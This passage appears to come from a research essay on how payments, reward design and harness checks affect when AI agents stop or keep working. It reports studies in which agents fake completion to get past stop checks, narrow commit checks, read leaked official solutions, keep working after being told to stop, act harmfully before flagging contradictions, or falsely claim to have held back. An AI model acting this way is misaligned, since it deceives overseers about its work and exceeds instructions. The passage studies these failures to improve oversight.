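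The same charge keeps agents away from hard tasks. In a smaller example from Ramchurn and colleagues, a task is worth 1 to the principal and costs the agents nothing to attempt. An agent gains 0.4 if it succeeds and loses 0.6 if it fails, so it breaks even at a 60% chance of success. An agent with a 30% chance would refuse the task, even though a free attempt is worth making.

To attract that agent, the principal would have to pay 0.7 for success and charge 0.3 for failure. This is expensive when the principal can't tell which agents are reliable, because all of them get the better terms. In the example, two agents share in the outcome, and the principal's largest expected payment rises from 0.4 to 1. That payment occurs at an 80% success rate, where the task is worth only 0.8 on average. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that the principal may prefer to do without the less reliable agents.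 If the success rate is low because the task is hard, doing without those agents means leaving hard tasks undone.

In the $12 example, a charge that stops an operator from quitting midway can also stop it from accepting the task. If the operator must pay $23 for every task it accepts but doesn't finish, success leaves it $35 better off than failure, and it would make nine attempts. But it would lose an average of $14.51 per task, so it would refuse the work. An advance fee of about $14.50 would offset that loss. An operator that took the fee and quit at once would still lose about $8.50.

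In theory, this combination gives the principal nearly the whole $10.65 gain, more than any scheme in the table does. But the operator must be able to afford the charge, so the combination would not suit an agent that has to fund itself from a small balance. Both parties must also agree on the odds. An operator that can recognise harder-than-average tasks will decline them and accept the rest at a profit.

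In training, a penalty for failure is even more likely to backfire, because the agent may avoid it by quitting, as Cursor found with invalid tool calls. Scoring quitting the same as failure solves this problem, but then the agent has no reason to stop when a task is impossible.

### Paying for an honest report of failure

A charge for failure also makes false completion more attractive, unless the charge for a false report is higher. If the charge is $23 and the principal accepts one false report in five, claiming success instead of admitting failure gains the operator an average of $7, because one time in five the operator avoids the charge and receives the $12 bonus.

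The obvious alternative is to pay for honest reports. Without any charge, a false report in the $12 example is worth $2.40 on average, so paying the same amount for an honest report of failure removes the advantage of lying. However, it makes quitting more valuable. If h is the payment for an honest report, the operator gives it up by succeeding, and another attempt is worth making only if

q × (R − h) > c

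With R at $12 and h at $2.40, an attempt that costs $1 is worth making only if its chance of success is above 10.4%. The first attempt has a 10% chance, so the operator would report failure honestly and immediately.

Combining the payment with a refund largely solves this. If the principal also refunds $0.70 per attempt, the operator makes eight attempts, only one fewer than with the refund alone. The operator could still collect $2.40 for doing nothing, so the payment should depend on evidence, such as a log of what the agent tried or the reason the task can't be done. That evidence could also save the principal from paying someone else to repeat the same attempts.

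A penalty for false reports costs less and does not reward quitting. If the principal catches four in five false reports, a $3 penalty for each one caught brings their average value to zero, because in every five the operator gains $12 once and loses $3 four times. If the principal caught only half, the penalty would have to be $12.

### Tolerance, deadlines and milestones

Some economic theory supports paying people even when their early work fails. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) analyses an agent that can use a familiar method or try a new one over two periods. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time, and a single success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of success to 80%. The new method is then worth trying first if its initial chance is at least 38%. That can be lower than the familiar method's chance because the agent can use the new method again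 if it works.

Paying for early success discourages trying new methods, because familiar ones are more likely to produce it. Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging new methods tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for later success. Under this contract, an agent that fails first and succeeds later earns more than one that succeeds first and fails later. The principal must also commit to the contract in advance, or it may be tempted to end it after the first failure.

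Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea on people running a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Participants began with a recipe and location that made a reasonable profit, but the best location needed a very different recipe. At the end, 40% of those paid a share of profits from every round were in the best location, compared with 60% of those paid a fixed wage and 80% of those paid a share of profits only from the last ten rounds.

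Another group had the same late-profit contract but knew that the game would end after ten rounds if their profits were too low. Only 45% of them found the best location, compared with 65% when Ederer and Manso also promised a payment to anyone whose game ended early. A harness that cuts off agents without early progress resembles this threat and might similarly favour quick, familiar approaches over ones that take longer to show results. This prediction is based on people playing a game, but the same experiment would be cheap to run with language-model agents.

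Tolerance needs a limit, or the agent could collect money indefinitely without making progress. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study multistage projects in which only the agent can see whether it has made progress. Their best contract guarantees funding up to a set date. If the agent then reports progress, it gets a fairly short final deadline. If it reports none, the project continues on probation, with a constant risk of random cancellation until the agent makes progress.

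The short deadline gives the agent a reason to be honest. An agent that falsely reports progress gets the same deadline as one that has finished the first stage, but has more work left to do. Probation also means the agent loses less by admitting that it is behind. A principal could apply these terms to a coding agent by setting a fixed budget, asking for a progress report when the budget runs out, and offering a larger but uncertain extension if the agent admits it has nothing yet.

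But random cancellation is hard to carry out. In a model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, the sponsor of a project responds to a late setback by choosing at random between cancelling the project and extending it. A sponsor that hasn't committed to the random choice grants more time instead. An agent's harness could make the commitment easier to keep by drawing the random number and ending the run without consulting anyone.

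Milestones can reduce early quitting by revealing sooner whether a task is possible. According to *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, investors use them to learn about a project's quality at lower cost, for instance by asking for a prototype. Suppose a test could show at the start whether the $12 task is solvable. If the task is solvable, each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and the agent should continue until it succeeds, at an average cost of $5. The operator would average $3.50 before paying for the test, compared with 26 cents without one.

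The operator would therefore pay up to $3.24 for the test. The test is worth up to $6.85 to the operator and principal together, so the principal should contribute if the price is between these amounts. Such a test avoids the usual conflict between persistence and waste, because failures no longer make the operator doubt that the task can be done. Real tests are less reliable, and an agent can build a prototype that passes a test without making the rest of the task easier.

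Paying at a milestone recreates the problem in the ten-part example, because the agent can take the money and quit. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* cites several other models in which all payment should come at the end if only one agent does the work. This conflicts with partial credit only when the principal pays for completed parts. The principal can instead use milestones to decide whether to keep funding the work, and withhold the operator's profit until the task is finished. With the computing refund, the operator would not have to finance a long task in the meantime.

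### Rewarding progress without paying for unfinished work

A developer who rewards progress in training faces the same difficulty, and potential-based shaping solves it exactly. The developer assigns a number, called the potential Φ, to every state of the task, such as the share of parts completed. Each step then adds to the score

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. The potential must return to zero when the run ends, however it ends.

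Suppose the discount factor γ is 1 and a finished ten-part task scores 1. Each completed part raises the potential by 0.1, so an agent that completes six parts collects 0.6 in shaping reward. If it then stops, the potential falls to zero and the agent loses that 0.6. An agent that completes all ten parts collects 1.0 in shaping reward, loses it at the end and keeps the 1 for finishing. The agent therefore gets a training signal after every part, but its total reward is zero unless it finishes the task.

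Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a whole run, every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first affects the total. Since the first potential is the same for every run from the same starting point, the behaviour that scored best before still scores best. If the developer forgets to reset the potential at the end, the agent keeps the 0.6 and the scheme becomes ordinary partial credit.

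This guarantee also means that potential-based shaping can't fix a reward that favours quitting. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, a 30-step task was worth trying only if the chance of success was above 29%, and shaping would not change that threshold. It can only help the model discover how to finish, which would raise the chance of success.

In GRPO, even this benefit disappears if training uses only the total score of each run. Shaping changes the totals of all attempts at a task by the same amount, so their average changes by that amount too, and each attempt's difference from the average stays the same. The developer would have to score individual steps for the shaping to have any effect.

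### Penalising only correct answers

A developer has to change the step penalty itself to change the best policy. If the penalty of 0.01 per step applies only to runs that succeed, a failed run loses no points. A 30-step task then scores 0.70 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so trying is better than quitting at any chance of success. This removes the 29% threshold, and the same holds for any task shorter than 100 steps. However, a hopeless run of 150 steps now scores the same as one that the agent ends after 10, so training no longer teaches the agent to recognise failure early.

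Ning and colleagues apply their penalty only to correct answers, and they centre it so that the bonuses and penalties within a group add up to zero. If three correct answers take 2, 4 and 9 steps, the average is 5 and the range is 7, so the shorter two gain 3/7 and 1/7 of the penalty's weight and the longest loses 4/7. The model therefore can't raise the group's total score by making every answer shorter, only by getting more of them right.

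Even so, they found that the penalty could still lead the model to shorten its reasoning at the expense of accuracy. They therefore reversed it on any problem where some attempts were wrong, so that longer correct answers scored higher. They weighted this reward for length 1,000 times as heavily as the penalty. After training, neither version of the model ever reasoned for longer than its maximum before training. Most of the change was toward shorter reasoning, and the average length fell by more than half in both versions. On this evidence, rewarding long answers to hard problems is not enough to make a model work longer on them, at least for a 1-billion-parameter model doing school mathematics.

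### Scaling the penalty by difficulty

*Apriel-Reasoner* describes a milder change with better results. Training allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens and penalised only those longer than 14,000. The penalty rose steadily from 0 at that length to 1 at the limit. For a correct answer, the developers multiplied the penalty by the share of attempts at the same problem that were correct. A correct answer of 15,000 tokens would lose 0.5 without this adjustment, but 0.06 if it was the only correct one among eight attempts.

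Wrong answers kept the full penalty, so an answer that failed at 15,000 tokens still scored 0.5 less than one that failed at 1,000. Suppose every attempt at a problem takes 15,000 tokens. With the ordinary penalty, an attempt scores better on average than a short answer that is certain to fail only if it succeeds more than half the time. Scaling the penalty lowers this threshold to about 40%, and removing the penalty from wrong answers would eliminate the threshold. With or without scaling, answers below 14,000 tokens carry no penalty, which probably does more than the scaling to encourage persistence.

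The developers trained two versions of a 15-billion-parameter model that differed only in this scaling. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the model scored 73.3% before training, 71.7% with the fixed penalty and 78.3% with the scaled one. The scaled version used 2% more tokens than the fixed one, and both used about a third fewer than the original model. On a test of programming problems, scaling raised accuracy from 67.7% to 70.8% with 6% more tokens. On two tests of general and scientific knowledge, the gains were smaller and the model used about 28% more tokens.

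On the six AIME problems that the fixed-penalty model solved less than a quarter of the time, scaling raised accuracy from 10% to 22%, but on the 19 problems that model solved at least three-quarters of the time, accuracy slipped from 96% to 94%. Some of this pattern would appear even if scaling had no effect, because the developers grouped the problems by the fixed-penalty model's own results. Any other model of similar ability would tend to do better on that model's worst problems and worse on its best.

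The answer lengths are harder to explain that way. On the six hardest problems, wrong answers grew from about 22,800 tokens to 27,600, while correct answers to the easiest problems became 6% shorter. The model trained with scaling seems to have worked longer on hard problems before failing, which is what a remedy for early quitting should produce. But six problems is a small sample, and longer wrong answers are an improvement only if some of the extra attempts succeed.

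These tests required a single answer, and none involved an agent that could stop halfway through a job. The closest test on agents is Ma and colleagues' comparison, in which agents trained without a per-turn discount completed more hard tasks than agents trained with one. A direct test would train three versions of the same agent and count how often each stops early. One version would have a step penalty on all runs, another on successful runs only, and the third on successful runs in proportion to the solve rate.

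## When an agent should be allowed to stop

The remedies so far are meant to keep an agent working, but an agent should leave many tasks unfinished. In the $12 example, half the tasks are impossible, so every attempt at them is wasted. Other tasks are possible but dangerous. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to cancel a flight and rebook under conditions that turn out to contradict each other. Seven of the 17 models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would leave a real traveller stranded. Others are safe and possible but take more work than they are worth, such as a long search for a bug in software that its users are about to replace.

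### Efficient quitting

Quitting is efficient when another attempt would cost everyone affected more than they can expect to gain from it. In the notation of the stopping condition, another attempt is worth making only if

q × V > c + v + h

V is now the value of the finished task to everyone, and h is the expected harm from the attempt. The other terms are as before, except that c now includes other people's time, such as a reviewer's.

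The table applies this to the tasks in the $12 example.

| Whose gains and losses count | Value of finishing | Cost and harm per attempt | Best number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's | $12 | $1 | 2 |
| The operator's and the principal's | $40 | $1 | 9 |
| Everyone's, if each attempt does $1 of harm to others | $40 | $2 | 5 |
| Everyone's, if finishing is worth another $60 to others | $100 | $1 | 14 |

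A contract that suits both the operator and the principal can therefore still make an agent persist too long or quit too soon. An agent can rarely estimate V or h well, so the definition is most useful to the people who set its budget and rules. Benchmarks that give every unfinished task a zero score an efficient stop the same as a premature one.

### Stopping before doing harm

The harm term matters most when an agent can move money or unlock doors. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 model setups in 144 simulated scenarios with tools such as bank accounts, health records and smart locks. The requests were harmless but left out important information. In one, the user asked the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access without making clear who she was.

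Each setup ran with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second said the agent could quit at any time, and the third told it to quit if it lacked information or couldn't rule out bad consequences. Another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. With the third prompt, average safety rose by 0.39 points and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23 while its helpfulness barely changed.

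The small average loss of helpfulness is somewhat misleading. Among the six commercial models, the average loss was about 0.10, and GPT-4o fell from 1.18 to 0.87. The six open-weight setups gained slightly, but five of them quit fewer than 9% of tasks, so their results provide little evidence of how quitting affects helpfulness. Most models also started with a helpfulness score of only about 1, so their scores could not fall far.

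Bonagiri and colleagues also chose only risky scenarios, so an agent that quit everything would have looked very safe. The experiment therefore can't show how often the third prompt would make an agent drop ordinary work. Taken literally, that prompt applies to almost any task, since an agent can seldom rule out every bad consequence.

Liu and colleagues addressed this problem by testing models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but not the other, because of a single change such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

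The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out but only 59.1% of those they should decline. Only Opus 4.7 did better on the tasks it should decline. The models got the fewest pairs right when evidence conflicted (28%) and the most when tools were missing (67%).

Newer models may not close the gap through greater ability alone. A model that completed the first task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the second. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models improved at declining by 13 and 22 points, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at declining. Training that rewards only completed tasks could produce this pattern, but Liu and colleagues did not test the cause.

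The models often had the information they needed. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned that reason to the agent.

### Persisting when it no longer helps

Agents also keep going after judging that their efforts are getting nowhere. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents two-part factual questions, a search tool and a budget of eight actions. In some runs the tool had failed and returned only paragraphs about unrelated subjects. When asked on a separate copy of the conversation, the models called these results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions.

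Stopping would have been worthwhile. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one without being forced to. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right from memory.

The original prompt left out the budget and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search may have seemed to carry no penalty. But when Zhang and colleagues stated both, the smaller models waited until their last action to answer. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without improving them. Deducting 0.05 points per search, when a correct answer earned 1 point, didn't make the smaller models stop earlier either.

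In another experiment, agents had to make a chart draw in under 150 milliseconds. When a run was just short of the target, the experimenters inserted a notice saying that the team had dropped the task, would delete the work that night and needed nothing further. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro frequently kept optimising anyway. Gemini did so even when the notice told it to end the task immediately.

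The experimenters think these models may care about solving the problem for its own sake. In one run, DeepSeek wrote that it was very close and would try one more thing before giving up. A habit of finishing tasks, learned from training rewards, would produce the same behavior. Whatever the cause, the extra work had no value to the team, so it was inefficient if it used any resources.

An accurate list of the remaining steps doesn't fully solve this. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) gave agents projects in which the user cancelled some steps and mentioned others again after they were done. Without step-by-step reasoning, a large Qwen model handled 38% of projects without error when given only the conversation and 55% with an exact checklist. Telling it at each turn what the checklist implied raised this to 84%, and a harness that refused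 invalid actions raised it to 98%. Step-by-step reasoning made these differences considerably smaller.

The same kind of agent can also give up too soon. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) put a price on every action and gave each task a budget. On questions that a cheap search could answer, Claude Sonnet overspent 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. On 115 questions that required an expensive research tool, GPT-5.4 never used the tool and gave up on 45. Raising the budget from too little to enough for the expensive option increased GPT-5.4's use of it only from 0 to 3%, so a larger budget would have done little to keep this agent from quitting.

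### Work after the solution

An agent's persistence looks more wasteful in hindsight than it is. In the main tests in *Termination Lag*, a median of 35 to 60% of the steps in solved runs came after the code was already correct. The agents used roughly half to two-thirds of these steps to check their work. In 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, later edits broke it and the agent never repaired it.

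But the agents couldn't see the tests that would grade them, so some of their checking was worthwhile even when it changed nothing. Across the models and sets of tasks, the first edit was correct in 38 to 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct version. An agent that always submitted its first edit would have failed 18 to 62% of the tasks it could solve.

Comparing effort settings on the same task gives a clearer measure of waste. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at several settings on mathematics, science, command-line and programming tasks. They looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort gained nothing. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

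The agents also spent some of the extra effort finding a shortcut. The programming tasks came with a history of the code that sometimes contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at its highest setting, "xhigh". After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77% to 59%.

Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much on the tasks it solved at every setting.

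Sun and colleagues found that a simple rule did better than fixing the effort in advance. The agent starts at the lowest effort setting and tries again at the highest only if the first attempt fails an outside check. With this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 88.6% of command-line tasks, compared with 83.0% at its highest setting alone, and the cost was 17.4% lower. For four of the eight models, however, costs on these tasks went up. The rule gives the agent a second attempt whenever the first one fails, which would help even if effort made no difference. It also needs a reliable check, which many real tasks lack.

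### Keeping agents at work

The simplest way to influence when an agent stops is to add an instruction to its prompt. Bonagiri and colleagues found that permitting an agent to quit had much less effect than listing the conditions for quitting. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues told agents to answer after five useless results, the agents followed the rule partly or not at all. The evidence on instructions to persist is weaker. Fu says that simply forcing agents to continue helps a lot, but gives no figures.

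A harness can instead prevent the agent from stopping. Anthropic's Claude Code does this through "stop hooks". Vanik's phrase-matching script was one, and a hook can also run tests and block the stop if any fail. The built-in /goal command keeps the agent working until a model judges that a condition written in ordinary language has been met.

Such a check can trap an agent on an impossible task. Anthropic's documentation warns operators about conditions that can never be met, and Claude Code ends the turn anyway after eight blocks in a row. But the count restarts whenever the model uses a tool. An agent that reran a test that could never pass after every block would never reach eight, so the operator also needs a limit on time or spending.

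Restart loops go further by opening a new session after the agent has stopped. In each session, the agent compares the work so far with the original request and tries to close the gap. In a comparison of five harnesses on eight long tasks, such a loop beat a single session on every task measured. The tasks included rewriting the version-control program Git in another language and building a browser game. The company that ran the comparison used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at very high effort settings.

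Adding a fixed plan to the loop made results worse on every task from an outside benchmark. The agents followed assumptions made before the work began and marked their own items as done. Planning one stage at a time and having a separate tester approve each stage recovered most of that loss. The company's harness, in which a model could also change the plan or stop the work, did best on five of the eight tasks. The plain restart loop did best on the other three but cost more than twice as much per task.

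The company was testing its own product and used only eight tasks. The plain loop also used far more computing than a single session, which may explain part of its advantage. On the Git task, its score rose from 0.16 after the first session to 0.27 after the thirty-sixth, an average gain of about 0.003 per session. Whether the last session was efficient depends on how much a gain of that size is worth. The loop has no rule for judging this and stops when it runs out of sessions or time.

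### Ending hopeless runs

Other methods try to identify failing runs and end them. The simplest successful version comes from Zhang, Wan and colleagues, whose harness forced the agent to answer after it judged five results in a row useless. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across working and failing tools rose from 50% to 60%, and all the other models improved too. For some of the smaller models, stating the budget raised success at least as much. Forcing an answer also had the advantage that agents still stopped at the same point when the budget doubled.

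This rule suits tasks where the agent can still give a useful answer when it stops. Stopping with a program half repaired is different, because it loses any chance of finishing the repair. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a group of small language models on past programming runs to predict failure from the latest few steps, and ends a run when the predicted risk passes a threshold.

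On one standard set of problems, the monitor reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5%. It preserved 99% of the successful runs but stopped only 5% of the failing ones. On harder problems with GPT-5.6 Luna, it reduced the cost per solved task by 24% but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what else the operator can do with the money. Luna would have solved 144 of these problems without the monitor and about 104 with it. Based on the reported percentages, the monitor saved about 1.6 times the original cost of a solved task for each solution lost. If a solved task is worth ten times its computing cost, ending those runs is inefficient. It may still suit an operator with a fixed budget and an endless supply of similar tasks, who could spend the savings on solving more of them. Those extra solutions don't help a principal who is waiting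 for one particular repair.

An accurate monitor can cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5 was the best at predicting which of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs would fail, but using it as the monitor raised the cost per solved task by 35% on the standard problems. Its checks alone cost $127, compared with 44 cents for the small models.

Some monitors restart a failing run instead of abandoning the task. The one in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) passes useful partial work to the next attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that this monitor cut token use by 14.6 to 20.4% when set to abort 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

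A low chance of success is not enough to justify a restart. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) considers an agent that has used 20,000 tokens and has 55,000 left. If continuing has a 20% chance of success and a fresh attempt within the remaining budget has 15%, the agent should continue, even though it will probably fail. If the monitor has only detected that the task is hard, a new attempt will face the same difficulty, and the operator would do better to screen out hard tasks before the agent starts them.

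A separate model can also advise the agent during a run. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested this on 21 command-line tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the agent. A small decision model called Jev stepped in after repeated failures, at regular checkpoints, and whenever the agent tried to finish. Jev could let the agent continue, tell it to investigate, recover or check its work, or abandon the run.

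Jev raised the cost per attempt by 19%, and the pass rate was 73.0% with or without it. With only 21 tasks, a difference of around ten points in the pass rate could have gone undetected, but the cost rose on 15 of them. A placebo that gave advice at random, as often as Jev had in earlier trials, had a similar pass rate and cost 18% less than Jev (geometric mean across tasks).

Jev was fairly good at ranking finished work by how likely it was to pass, but it rated that likelihood much too low overall. Without a controller, 87% of the runs in which the agent asked to finish succeeded. When Vats replayed those requests to Jev, Jev recommended more checking in 29 of 53 cases. Much of its advice was therefore to keep checking work that was already correct.

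Jev and the two other controllers had the option to abandon a run in 189 trials, but never did. On one task, all 15 attempts across the whole experiment failed, and each continued until it ran out of time or money. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of advice can be wasteful, but it hardly tests whether abandoning hopeless runs would save money.

### Blocking the exit without changing the payoff

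The main objection to stop checks is that an agent that would have quit openly may fake completion instead. Suppose an agent can't finish a task, and the harness lets it stop only when a check passes. The agent can keep working until it reaches a limit, or it can get past the check with a workaround. If honest work would use another $5 of computing and a workaround 10 cents, the workaround is the cheapest way to stop, because the agent can no longer stop by admitting failure. Faked completion is most likely on impossible tasks, where honest work never passes the check.

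Some evidence fits this prediction. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to push test failures out of a checker's view, as described earlier, after repeated orders to go back to work. In a version of the type-error task, DeepSeek v4 Pro left the errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, typically by writing a commit check that examined only the files in the current commit. Neither case was compared with runs without the block, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour the block caused.

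The quality of the review mattered. When the experimenters told DeepSeek that a text-matching program would review its check, the model often wrote something narrower to pass, based on what the program was likely to look for. Workarounds fell more when the experimenters said a senior engineer would review the check.

A check can also stop an agent from falsely claiming to be finished, if it covers the real requirement. In one of the chart runs, DeepSeek reached the speed target by spoiling the chart's appearance, noted that the automatic tests wouldn't catch this, and declared the work ready. Such runs were rare (2 of 77). The experimenters replayed the run many times from just before the decision, adding a notice that the missing test was active again, and the cheating disappeared. A notice that the test was still switched off had little effect. This is good evidence about the check, but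 it comes from a single run of one model.

Allowing an agent to stop honestly may not be enough either. In a number-guessing game, DeepSeek could submit −1 if it couldn't find the answer. In some runs, it had already looked up the secret number, considered submitting −1, and then wrote that it wanted to pass. The game was graded pass or fail on the submitted number, so submitting −1 was certain to fail. An honest exit is more likely to work if taking it is also rewarded, as with the rewards for honest failure reports discussed earlier.

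The evidence supports a warning about weak checks more strongly than a general claim that blocking an exit causes lying. A direct test would use both possible and impossible tasks, and vary whether the harness blocks agents from exiting with unfinished work and whether it accepts a documented stop. Experimenters would count finished tasks, honest stops and false completions in each version. If the objection is right, blocking should increase false completions mainly on impossible tasks, and accepting a documented stop should reduce them.

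### What a stop report should contain

A harness that accepts honest stops needs a way to distinguish them from quitting. Liu and colleagues count a stop as correct only if the agent explicitly declines or asks for clarification. In 17.8% of runs on tasks that agents should have declined, the agent held back from the harmful action but never said so, which left the user with no useful signal. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. An acceptable report therefore has to cover both what the agent did and why it stopped.

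| What the report should state | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Which requirements are met, unmet or untested | Test results and the record of files read |
| What the agent tried and what happened | The log of commands and their output |
| Why it stopped, such as an impossible requirement, a risk of harm, poor odds or a spent budget | A reproducible obstacle, the specific risk, the record of failures or the remaining budget |
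| What it has already changed, especially anything hard to undo | The log of changes to files, accounts and bookings |
| What would make it worth continuing | The missing information, permission, tool or budget |

The principal's next step depends on why the agent stopped. If a requirement is impossible, the principal has to change the task, because a larger budget won't help. If the agent stopped only because its odds were poor, another agent might succeed. The principal can't choose between these responses if the agent reports only "could not complete".

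The harness should fill in as much of the form as it can from its own logs. In the file-review experiment, a log of opened files would have exposed the false claims with almost no extra work. An automatic record also keeps it easy for an agent to stop honestly. If an agent had to write a long justification to stop but only one word to claim success, the form would reward a false claim of success.
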